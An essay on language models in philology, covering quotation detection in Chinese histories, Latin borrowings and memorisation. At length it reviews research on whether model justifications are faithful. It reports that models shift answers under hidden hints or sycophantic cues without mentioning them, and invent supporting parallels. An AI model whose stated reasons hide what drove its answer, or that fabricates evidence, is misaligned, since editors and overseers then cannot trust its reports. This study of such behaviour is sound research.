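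A model that reads two long texts can easily invent a quotation, so Wang and colleagues required it to look up the exact position of each fragment with a search tool before submitting a pair. The program then extracted the text at those positions and rejected the pair unless it matched the quoted words. About a quarter of all submissions failed this check, and one model produced two-thirds of those failures. Every request had to end with at least one accepted pair or an explicit statement that there was none, so that a crash would not be mistaken for a negative result.

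The check guarantees that both fragments exist but cannot show that one comes from the other, so the study relied on experts to judge this. Twelve models proposed 3,489 different pairs. Two experts judged each pair independently, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. The experts accepted 2,533 pairs, or 73 percent.

Of the two experts, one accepted 55 percent of the proposals and the other accepted 99 percent. Wang and colleagues argue that they differed only in strictness, because the lenient expert accepted everything that the strict one did. But the lenient expert rejected only about 20 proposals, too few to show that the two shared a criterion. Cohen's kappa for this decision, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.01. That is the highest value possible with such different acceptance rates, so it mainly reflects the difference in strictness. If only the strict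 expert's judgments are used, every model's precision falls by 9 to 23 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changes.

For the 1,930 pairs that both experts accepted, they also labelled the kind of borrowing.

| Dimension | What the expert decides | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-marking | Whether the history names or signals its source | 86% | 0.77 |
| Form | Quotation or paraphrase | 87% | 0.71 |
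| Aspect | Whether it borrows content or structure | 99% | 0.70 |
| Function | Background, support, application or critique | 59% | 0.32 |
| Stance | Positive, neutral, negative or complex | 77% | 0.27 |

The experts agreed well on what was visible in the text but poorly on what the historian was trying to do. (The aspect labels are of little use to a historian, since about 97 percent of them were "content".) In one passage, a courtier defends the crown prince by calling him "diligent and fond of learning", a phrase from the *Analects*. Both experts took it for an unmarked quotation with a positive stance. One thought that the courtier was using Confucius to support his claim, the other that he was applying Confucius's standard to a living person. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and the experts disagreed in the same way on 345 pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore treat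 the labels for function and stance as exploratory.

### Twelve models and their stated confidence

Precision ranged from 56 to 93 percent. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Pairs proposed | Valid | Precision | Cost per valid pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 2.1 Turbo | 367 | 341 | 92.9% | $2.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 426 | 394 | 92.5% | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 443 | 390 | 88.0% | $0.05 |
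| GLM-5.2 | 583 | 478 | 82.0% | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 455 | 350 | 76.9% | $0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 578 | 323 | 55.9% | $2.00 |

Several of these models are their makers' smaller versions, so the table is not a ranking of the companies. Even the lowest precision here is far above the 6 percent from the Latin classifier that judged every pair. The tasks are not directly comparable, because a model that reads two chapters and picks out a few borrowings does not have to reject thousands of sentence pairs one by one.

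Recall was much lower. The most productive of the twelve models found 572 of the 2,533 valid pairs, or 23 percent, and most models found between 13 and 19 percent. True recall is probably higher, because the study counts two proposals as different if their boundaries differ by even one punctuation mark, so two models that found the same borrowing could each be credited with a separate pair. This counting rule also complicates the comparison with two manual surveys, which counted 237 and 447 quotations. Individual models found 323 to 572 valid pairs, but a philologist might count some of those pairs as one quotation.

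When two or more models proposed the same pair, it was valid 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.1 percent when only one did. But 68 percent of the pairs were proposed by only one model, so a scholar who kept only those found by several would discard about 1,540 of the 2,533 valid pairs, or 61 percent. It makes more sense to use agreement to decide which pairs to check first.

The models also wrote a confidence between 0 and 1 for each proposal as part of their answer, which is different from the probability a model assigns to a token. This stated confidence separated valid from invalid proposals quite well, with an AUROC of 0.85 (chance is 0.5), and 96.6 percent of the proposals above 0.9 were valid. At lower values, fewer proposals were valid than the stated confidence implied. A scholar can use it to sort proposals, but she would have to check a sample at 0.7 before assuming that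 seven in ten proposals at that level are valid. The share she judges valid would also depend on whether she is as strict as the first expert or as lenient as the second.

Wang and colleagues then used DeepSeek V4 Flash to compare the *Analects* with all twenty-four official histories, which span eighteen centuries. It found 5,766 pairs, and they expect about one in eight to be wrong. Later histories quoted the same passage somewhat less literally, but the proportions of quotations and unmarked borrowings showed no clear trend. The experts had checked the model only on the *Book of Han*, so nobody knows whether it is equally accurate on much later histories.

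### Recalling a parallel instead of finding it

A model that links two passages may have compared them, or it may have learned of the link from a commentary in its training data. Knowing the *Aeneid* by heart would help any Latinist, but having read that a certain line of Jerome comes from Virgil helps only with lines that commentators have discussed. A model that relies on commentaries will do well on famous texts, which researchers use for testing, and worse on the neglected ones where scholars most need help. *Loci Similes* is vulnerable to this problem because earlier scholarship documents all but one of its 1,490 references.

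A model's skill at classifying poems is hard to separate from its memory of them. In *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024) asked language models to identify the form of English poems, and checked which poems GPT-4 had memorised and which appeared in common training collections. They found that memorisation might improve performance, but the results were inconclusive. Memorised poems are not a random sample. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), earlier research by D'Souza and Mimno found that the best predictor of whether ChatGPT had memorised a poem was its inclusion in a 1983 Norton anthology. Anthologised poems are also the ones that critics discuss most, and they may be unusually clear examples of their form. A model could therefore do better on these poems because it has memorised them, because it has seen more criticism of them, or because their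 form is easier to identify.

In a cleaner test, Umphrey and colleagues had a language model write a new short parable in Koine Greek about a fish and a tree, with motifs and words from Matthew 7. Claude 3 Opus identified the tree that bears good fruit and the likeness between deep roots and a foundation of rock. It also listed *agathos*, "good", as a rare word, although the word occurs 101 times in the New Testament. The model cannot have taken these parallels from a commentary on the parable, so it can find some links by comparison. But this was one text with fairly obvious echoes, and the test does not show how the model found the links in the real passages.

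Cameron ran a larger version of this test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different language model wrote four passages in McCarthy's style and planted biblical echoes in them. All three models found every echo and reported almost none in imitations without biblical content. But they all missed a well-documented parallel in *The Road*, where the clocks stop at 1:17, a time critics connect with Revelation 1:17. Cameron argues that models relying on remembered criticism would have done best on such cases.

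The result is evidence against pure recall, but the planted echoes were easy to spot because they came from some of the best-known verses in the Bible, such as those about the falling sparrow and the flesh that is like grass. The parallel in *The Road* depends on a number instead of wording, so the models may have missed it simply because it is harder to see. A stricter test would plant echoes of obscure verses as well as famous ones, and include passages that sound biblical but echo no verse.

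Scholars could also test models on their own unpublished notes, or on links first published after a model's training ended, since both would provide real allusions of realistic difficulty. To test for false alarms, Cameron suggests searching works that are too early for the supposed influence. Plautus died more than a century before Virgil was born, so any echo of Virgil that a model finds in Plautus is a stock phrase, a borrowing by Virgil or a false match.

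## Whether a justification shows how the label was reached

A model's justification is plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to the label. A justification can easily be plausible without being faithful.

Suppose an editor uses a model to classify the change from *qatala*, "he killed", to *qātala*, "he fought". Her prompt includes an earlier editor's note calling the change orthographic. The model returns the label "spelling", with the justification that the readings differ by a single alif, a letter that scribes often added or left out. She deletes the note and runs the prompt again, and the label changes to "single minor word", which is correct under her codebook. The note led to the wrong label but does not appear in the justification. The remark about the alif is true, and a reader with little Arabic might well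 accept it.

If the model had written that it was following the earlier editor, its justification would have been faithful but would have given her no linguistic reason to accept the label. If the earlier editor had been right, the label and the model's stated reasons could both have been correct, but the justification would still have been unfaithful because it left out the editor's influence.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Similarly, GPT-3.5's claim that the Greek word *saphes* had a masculine ending might convince a beginner but not a Hellenist. An expert can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness usually requires changing the input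 or the reasoning and running the model again.

### Before or after the label

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. The two orders give the model different things to work from:

label first: P(label | prompt), then P(justification | prompt, label)

reasons first: P(justification | prompt), then P(label | prompt, justification)

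When a model writes the label before the justification, the justification cannot have influenced the label. The model is continuing a text that already contains the label, and the most likely continuation is an argument for that label, whether or not it is correct. The argument may still name the factors that led to the label. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates causal faithfulness, which requires the label to depend on the written reasons, from explanatory faithfulness, which only requires the reasons to describe the decision accurately. A justification written after the label can have only explanatory faithfulness.

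When the model writes its reasons before the label, the label can depend on them, but it doesn't have to. The earlier editor's note may make the label "spelling" nearly certain before the model writes anything. Or the note may influence the reasons, which then determine the label. In both cases, the model can leave the note out of its stated reasons.

Siegel and colleagues observed that models also tend to be more confident in a label when the explanation comes first. If a model writes a paragraph arguing for "spelling" and then gives that label a probability of 0.99, the probability partly reflects how well the label fits the paragraph, so it is a poor measure of how clear the manuscript evidence is.

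Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out at length before its answer. Researchers first prompted it with instructions such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to do it without such instructions, and the reasoning often appears separately from the visible answer. If an editor asks one of these models to give reasons before the label, the model may already have chosen the label in its earlier reasoning. In that case, it writes the reasons after choosing the label, even though they come before the label in the answer.

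Whether the model gives the label or the supporting evidence first can change the label. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared the two orders on five datasets. For GPT-4, the order made a significant difference on three of them, and giving the label first was mostly better. Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference. Asking GPT-4 for evidence raised its accuracy by 7.9 and 5.0 points on two datasets and had little effect on the others. An editor who has tested a prompt that returns only labels should therefore test it again after adding a request for justifications.

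### Adding a cue to the prompt

The most direct test of faithfulness recreates the situation with the earlier editor's note. Researchers put a cue in the prompt, select the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the model mentions the cue.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice exam questions containing six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer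 than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of a model's reasoning does not show that it is complete.

Young then gave the same kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs that included one, or about 29 percent. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

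What Young calls sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with other people's suggestions, are the most like the editor's note. Their acknowledgement rate across the 12 models was 53.9 percent, the second lowest of the six types of hint. This figure is uncertain because Young reports that three methods of deciding whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods, measured by kappa, fell as low as 0.06.

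Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young also describes, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. An earlier editor's label is usually a helpful hint, so if the pattern holds for manuscripts, a model will seldom mention that label when the label is correct.

The visible answer is less complete than the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer:

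| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The justification a program stores in an edition is part of the answer, so the relevant figure for an editor is about 33 percent. The counts are based on keywords, so they would also include reasoning in which the model mentions the hint but rejects it.

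A justification is clearly incomplete if it omits a cue that changed the label, because the researcher knows that the cue was one real cause. A justification that mentions the cue may still be wrong about everything else. If the cue has no effect on the label, the test gives no result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cues change the label less often as models improve, which leaves fewer cases for the test to examine.

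An editor can run a cue test on her own material. She has the model label 100 pairs of readings with her usual prompt, then label them again with an added note that attributes a randomly chosen wrong label to an earlier editor. Some labels will change whatever she adds, so she also needs a third run with a note of similar length that suggests no label.

### Swapped labels in model judges

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave cues to five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that were judging which of two summaries was better. In most of their experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no reason to prefer either. Labels presented one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program.

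When the researchers first showed the labels the wrong way round and then corrected them, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases. When the judges reasoned through a list of criteria before the verdict, the figure was still 76 to 82 percent. It fell to between 5 and 22 percent under a stricter procedure, in which the judge first writes notes that quote the texts, can't revise them, and must derive its scores and verdict from the notes alone.

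Some of that improvement comes from ties. Without any labels, judges using the strict procedure called 82 to 94 percent of equivalent pairs equal, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A judge that has called a tie is less likely to switch sides. But a tie is the correct answer for these pairs, and the result suggests that settling the evidence before the verdict helps more than asking for reasons first.

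Tapwal and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that explanations shift towards the labels even when the verdict stays the same. They score an explanation 1 if its wording is closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to the other. Explanations unrelated to the labels could average about 0.5, but the highest average for any judge was about 0.43. The study has no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

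### Changing the text

An editor can also test a justification by changing the feature it names. If the justification for the label "spelling" is that two readings differ only by an alif, the editor can replace one reading with an unrelated verb and leave the earlier editor's note in place. If the label stays the same, the alif was not needed for it. If the label changes, the readings affected it, but the note may have too.

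Siegel and colleagues inserted a word into a text and, when the label changed, checked whether the justification mentioned that word. In one case, a passage described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the model had to decide whether the man was outdoors. At first it gave a probability of 99.8 percent to the answer that this could not be determined from the passage. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave a probability of 93.8 percent to the answer that he was outdoors. Its justification mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

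A model can pass this test by repeating the whole input, since every inserted word will then appear in the justification. This is a real problem with manuscript variants, where a justification often quotes both readings in full. Siegel and colleagues therefore compare how often justifications mention words that changed the label with how often they mention words that did not. With the cases sorted into a (label changed, word mentioned), b (changed, not mentioned), c (unchanged, mentioned) and d (unchanged, not mentioned), the correlation is

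φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose an inserted word changes the label in 20 of 100 cases, and the justification mentions the word in 12 of those and in 24 of the other 80. Then φ = (12 × 56 − 8 × 24) / 1,920 = 0.25. Justifications that repeated everything would mention the word in all 100 cases, so the mentions would not show which insertions changed the label. Across 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that larger, more capable models scored better on all of their measures. But the test only covers the inserted words, and a model could score well even if its justifications left out the influence of a note elsewhere in the prompt.

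Mayne and colleagues asked whether a justification helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and traffic dilemmas. The two questions in most pairs described real cases that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the justification for the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the justification delivered:

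gain = (accuracy with justification − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer correctly predicts 70 of 100 answers without justifications and 79 with them, errors fall from 30 to 21, a gain of 30 percent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the 18 models, so their justifications contain information about how they decide.

Most of that information did not depend on access to the model's workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's justification with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell slightly, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2 to 28.0 percent for Claude 4.5. Across all five families, the replacement kept 88 to 95 percent of the gain. The remainder is statistically significant and suggests that a model's justification contains some information about its decisions that another model's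 does not. But a justification seems to help mainly because it is a sensible argument for the label, which another model could have written.

In 5 to 15 percent of cases, the justification led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its justification was a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

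A justification can also pass this test without showing how the model reached the label. If a model copies the labels of an earlier editor who nearly always followed the root rule, a justification that cites the root will predict the model's labels well.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether answers depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They interrupted a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once. If the answer was already the same as the final one, the rest of the reasoning had probably made no difference. These are four of their eight tasks:

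| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Average share of answers that changed when cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Sentence completion | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| Easy science questions | 96% | 96% | 2% |

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In an algebra problem about televisions, the correct reasoning takes 24 percent of 30 percent and reaches 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model reached 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of the correct answer. The model was clearly using its written reasoning here. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, and paraphrasing it left accuracy about the same. The benefit of written reasoning therefore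 did not come from the extra computing time alone or from the exact wording.

Easy questions are the worrying case for editors, because when a model recognises a spelling variant immediately, its label depends little on the reasoning it then writes, though that reasoning may still be accurate. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning more than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Siegel and colleagues found larger models more faithful, but the two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A stronger model may depend less on its written reasoning and still be better at naming the factors behind a label.

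A cue in the prompt can also lead to reasoning that has no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined 100 examples and found that 58 percent of the responses contained at least one step that mattered to the answer, but only 15 percent did when the prompt included a cue.

If cutting or corrupting the reasoning changes the label, the model was using that reasoning, but the justification may still be incomplete. For example, the earlier editor's note might lead the model to write only about the alif, and this reasoning might then produce the label "spelling". Cutting the reasoning would change the label, so the justification would pass the test, even though it doesn't mention that the note led the model to ignore the verb form.

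### Comparing justifications with SHAP scores

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, measures how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A program adds the n parts of the input one at a time, records how much the output changes when part i arrives, and averages the change over all possible orders:

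φᵢ = (1 / n!) Σ [f(earlier parts and i) − f(earlier parts)]

Here f is the model's output and the sum runs over the n! orders. Suppose the probability of "spelling" is 0.10 when the model sees neither the two readings nor the earlier editor's note, 0.30 with the readings alone, 0.80 with the note alone and 0.90 with both. The note adds 0.70 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.65. The readings add 0.20 if they come first and 0.10 if they come second, which gives 0.15. The two values add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. A justification that discusses only the readings omits the note, which accounts for about four-fifths of that rise.

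Ten parts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs sample a few of the orders. SHAP can show that the note mattered, but not how the model used it. For example, if a model relied on the two verbs, SHAP cannot show whether it compared their roots or their spelling.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether features such as a company's debts would raise, lower or not affect their predictions in three financial tasks. On average, the answers matched the direction of the SHAP values between 25 and 57 percent of the time; guessing would give 33 percent. The questions were about each feature in general, not about a decision the model had just made, so the experiment tests a model's description of a feature's effect more than its justification of a label.

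*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of mathematics lessons that experts had rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Nine language models listed the ten sentences that most influenced the rating. On average, these lists shared only one or two sentences with the ten that SHAP selected. But the SHAP values came from separate fine-tuned classifiers, so the mismatch may just mean that different models relied on different sentences.

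Bueno and colleagues also deleted the selected sentences one by one and conclude that SHAP is more faithful, but their averages don't clearly support this. Deleting a sentence chosen by SHAP shifted the eight fine-tuned models' ratings by about 0.018 points on average, while deleting a sentence the nine language models had chosen themselves shifted theirs by about 0.017. The ratings of at least the best fine-tuned model varied very little, so a shift of the same size is relatively larger for that model, which favours SHAP. However, the model's average error was 0.96 points, exactly what a program would get by giving every lesson the median rating, so we would learn little about good feedback from even a perfect explanation of its ratings.

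Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, avoided the mismatch between models by measuring which words influenced a model's answer and which influenced its own explanation. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on one set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.18 with a method that hides words and 0.42 with one that uses the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input). With the first method, the worst of five explanations for the same answer averaged 0.05 and the best averaged 0.32. Training the models to write better-matched explanations raised the scores, but gains under one method did not carry over to the other. Since the methods give different results for which words matter, a low match with one of them does not prove that a justification is unfaithful.

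### Justifications of right and wrong labels

If wrong labels came with visibly worse justifications, a reader could use the justification to find errors. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, reports a difference of this kind for DeepSeek-R1. Simple classifiers that use only word counts identified words in each text that supported or contradicted a label, and Patil counted how many of them the justification mentioned. These are the results with one type of classifier:

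| Texts | Supporting words: right labels | Supporting words: wrong labels | Contradicting words: right labels | Contradicting words: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions (15 categories) | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

The pattern is consistent, but it does not show that the justifications of wrong labels were less faithful. Patil defines support and contradiction by the simple classifier's label. When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and the classifier right, any word that had led DeepSeek-R1 to its label would count as contradicting. The same asymmetry would therefore appear whether the justification of a wrong label was faithful or merely contained words that fit the label. Patil acknowledges that the measure compares justifications with outside evidence, not with DeepSeek-R1's own decision process. Admoni and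 colleagues did compare each explanation with the words behind the model's own answer, and they found almost no difference between right and wrong answers.

### Whether the tests suit language models

In their opinion paper of July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that most existing faithfulness tests do not suit justifications by language models. One reason is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a label may change after an edit but not because of it. This is true, but repeated runs can measure how much labels vary by chance. Mayne and colleagues estimated that random variation would have limited a perfect observer's gain to about 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for another. The actual gains were about 35 percent, so randomness explained less than half of the shortfall.

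Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's answer. So if deleting a word changes the label, a researcher cannot assume that the word's meaning was responsible. Meaningless edits of the same size would provide a baseline. But if a comma determined the label, a justification that cites the grammar of the sentence is unfaithful, and the test has correctly detected this.

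Herrewijnen and colleagues' third objection is that a model may ignore the text and answer from memory. In Jerome's echo of Virgil, an editor might delete *tuta*, the word that identifies the source, and find that the model still names Virgil because it has learned about the passage elsewhere. But as they themselves note, this can count as evidence that a justification citing the deleted word was unfaithful. They are more convincing when they warn that artificial edits can make a text unnatural and trigger odd behaviour. Using pairs of real cases, as Mayne and colleagues mostly did, avoids much of this problem, and a manuscript tradition offers an editor plenty of such pairs.

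These objections are good reasons to repeat runs, add control edits and use natural texts, but they do not make the tests worthless. Herrewijnen and colleagues also claim that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers. That seems too absolute, because models' own justifications have a small advantage over outsiders'. Researchers are developing ways to read a model's internal activity directly, but Herrewijnen and colleagues note that these are too complex for people without advanced expertise.

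### Evidence from humanities texts

These experiments used exam questions, medical and financial records, news, film reviews, summaries and school lessons. None involved classifying manuscripts, literary works or historical documents, and no faithfulness test on such material appears to have been published. Studies of humanities texts have shown that models' explanations can be wrong, which is a different problem from unfaithfulness. Brooks and colleagues found such errors with Greek grammar, and Umphrey and colleagues with supposedly rare words in the New Testament.

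Werner and Reiter's comparison of Woolf and Homer comes closest to a cue test, because adding scholarship on Woolf to the prompt made GPT-4o report far more links. But a critic might properly use that scholarship as evidence, so GPT-4o was not necessarily wrong to follow it. Nobody checked whether its answers mentioned the added scholarship as the reason for the changed verdict.

*Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related property, whether a model's reasons contradicted the evidence in its prompt. The model predicted grammatical features of languages. For 180 cases, five annotators made their own predictions from the same prompts and also checked the model's reasons against the evidence. This check can catch invented or misread evidence, but it would not catch the earlier editor's note, because the remark about the alif agreed with the readings.

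In the humanities, as in other subjects, a model can write a convincing argument for a label that it reached in another way. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, the average gain in prediction ranged from 43 percent on diabetes records to 6 percent on moral dilemmas, so the percentages do not carry over to the humanities. One dataset of dilemmas is weak evidence, but it suggests that justifications may be least informative about contested judgments, such as whether the Emmaus story imitates Homer.

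## Justifications as arguments an expert can check

An unfaithful justification can still contain a good argument. Philologists judge a proposed correction by the manuscripts, grammar and parallels that support it, and they do not reject it because its author first thought of it in a dream. The program that Cowen-Breen and colleagues used on Psellos gave no reasons at all when it flagged an error, yet the correction to *hēdu* is secure because the manuscript has that word. An editor could treat a model's justification in the same way, whatever led the model to its label. The case for doing so has four premises:

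1. Whether a label is right depends on the text and the codebook, not on who assigned it.
2. The justification consists of statements about the text, the codebook and the language.
3. An expert can check these statements without relying on the model.
4. If the statements are true and settle the label, the expert has good reason to accept it.

The first premise holds for categories with firm rules. Under the Arabic codebook, a change between two verbs that share a root is minor, no matter who points out the shared root. The premise is less secure for contested allusions, where scholars disagree about what would make a label right.

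The second premise fails when a model appeals to experience, for instance by writing that scribes often make a particular change. A palaeographer who dates handwriting to the tenth century may be unable to give all her reasons, but colleagues trust her because she has seen hundreds of dated manuscripts. Her judgement is testimony, and its value depends on her record. A model's claims about scribal habits have no value as testimony until someone has tested how often they are true.

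The third premise depends on the reader's expertise and on the available evidence, since nobody can check a reading in a manuscript they cannot see.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because a justification can be true and still omit the fact that matters. For instance, the remark that *qatala* and *qātala* differ by a single alif was true but left out the change of verb form. To notice the omission, an editor has to think about the pair almost as carefully as if she were labelling it herself.

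One experiment supports the idea that an explanation can be useful whether a person or a language model wrote it. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) added explanations by four language models to the training and test texts of BERT-type classifiers. On everyday sentence pairs, explanations by GPT-4o mini raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, compared with about 29 for human explanations. On health claims, the models' explanations helped more than the human ones. The researchers told the models not to hint at the answer, but some explanations may have done so anyway, which could account for part of the gain.

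Even when all four premises hold, they support only the label that the expert has checked. Suppose an editor checks 50 randomly chosen labels and finds every label right and every justification sound. If the other pairs are of the same kind, she can be fairly confident that at least 93 percent of their labels are right, but her estimate would be the same if the model had written no justifications. If an earlier editor's notes had guided the model on those 50 pairs, and the remaining pairs have no notes, she could not tell from the soundness of the justifications that accuracy would fall on the rest.

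### One justification in five parts

Suppose the model gives the change from *qatala* to *qātala* its correct label, "single minor word", and writes a longer justification. An editor can split it into parts and check each one:

| Part | What the model wrote | How the editor checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The readings differ by one alif | Compare them in the apparatus or in images of the manuscripts | True |
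| Rule | A change of verb form within one root is a minor change | Read the whole definition in the codebook | True |
| Grammar | *Qatala* and *qātala* are different forms of the same root | Look up the root in a dictionary | True |
| Parallel | The same scribe makes the same change at Luke 22:2 | Open the manuscript at that verse | False: it has "kill", like every other copy |
| Step to the label | One word changed and the root stayed the same, so the label is "single minor word" | Apply the rule and look for exceptions | Valid without the parallel |

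The editor needs to read the whole definition because a model can quote only part of it. The spelling category in Rdgai's codebook covers some added alifs but not this one, so a model could make "spelling" look correct by citing only the words about adding an alif.

The parallel is invented, but the label is right and can be justified without it. If the editor accepted the label only because of the parallel, she was right by luck. She should still delete the parallel, because Rdgai stores justifications in the edition file, and a later scholar studying this scribe's habits might count Luke 22:2 as a second case of the same confusion.

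Such mistakes may be common even when labels are accurate. If a justification makes four factual statements, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, and the mistakes are independent, only 81 percent of justifications (0.95⁴) will be free of error. Accuracy scores for labels do not measure these mistakes, but Rdgai's validation report includes the justifications for both correct and wrong labels, so an editor can check a sample of each.

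In other tasks, the argument depends on the parallels, for example when an editor uses VorlageLLM to infer the word order in a translator's Greek copy. If the model cites a verse as an example of the translator reversing the Greek order, and he did not, the argument may lose most of its support. A short script could confirm that every cited verse was in the prompt, but someone who can read both languages still has to decide whether a verse supports the conclusion.

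### Word-by-word explanations of Latin borrowings

An explanation can also consist of marks on the words themselves. In November 2026, Schelb and colleagues published such explanations for the 1,490 references in *Loci Similes*. In one of them, Virgil describes Aeneas pressing his care down in his heart, and the later poet Valerius Flaccus reuses the expression for Aeson, who presses down his fears. Each mark links a word in the later passage to its source and names what the later author did to it:

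| Operation | Virgil / Valerius Flaccus | Share of links in quotations | Share of links in allusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | *corde* / *corde* ("heart") | 85% | 48% |
| Inflection | *premebat* / *prementem* ("pressed" / "pressing") | 9% | 31% |
| Substitution | *curam* / *metus* ("care" / "fears") | 5% | 21% |

The passages average 26 words, but a pair has only about four links, so most words have none. Under the guideline, shared function words are never evidence on their own. An annotator may link words only within a stretch where at least two content words follow the source closely and in order, or where the two passages share one rare and unmistakable phrase. Within that stretch, a word that replaces a source word counts as a substitution even if their meanings are unrelated.

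For each word in the later passage, the model gives a score to every word in the source and to two further options, "no source" and "part of a citing formula" (such as *ut ait Maro*, "as Virgil says"). It turns the scores into probabilities and then names the operation:

P(source word s, operation k) = P(link to s) × P(operation k | link to s)

The scores depend partly on a BERT model's encoding of both passages and partly on 23 facts about each pair of words, such as whether they share a dictionary form.

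The 25,000 artificial pairs used at the start of training taught the model that most words have no source. It learned an annotator's conventions, such as which spelling differences to ignore, only from the corrected pairs. The macro-averaged F1 was 0.846 with 200 pairs chosen for their uncertainty, 0.835 with 200 chosen at random, and 0.844 with all the annotated pairs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty rather than at random therefore raised F1 by only about 0.01, and the artificial pairs seem to have done more to reduce the annotation needed.

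A final rule that identical words always count as copies raised the best score to 0.854. That score is an average across operations, and F1 was 0.78 for inflections but only 0.54 for substitutions, which are most common in allusions, where a philologist most needs help. The model missed the link between *miseros nautas* and *miseris nautis*, both "wretched sailors", and wrongly linked *crurum*, "of legs", to *boum*, "of cattle". When the researchers gave it random pairs of passages with no borrowing, it produced a false link in at most about one pair in five.

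All these scores measure agreement with one annotator, a Latinist who corrected the model's suggestions. Nobody knows how often a second Latinist would have drawn the same links, or how many the first would have drawn without those suggestions.

### Marked words compared with free text

Marked words are easier to check than a paragraph. Each link is one small claim about two visible words, and a Latinist can accept or reject it in seconds. The model can only link words that are in the two passages, so it cannot invent a parallel, although it can link unrelated words.

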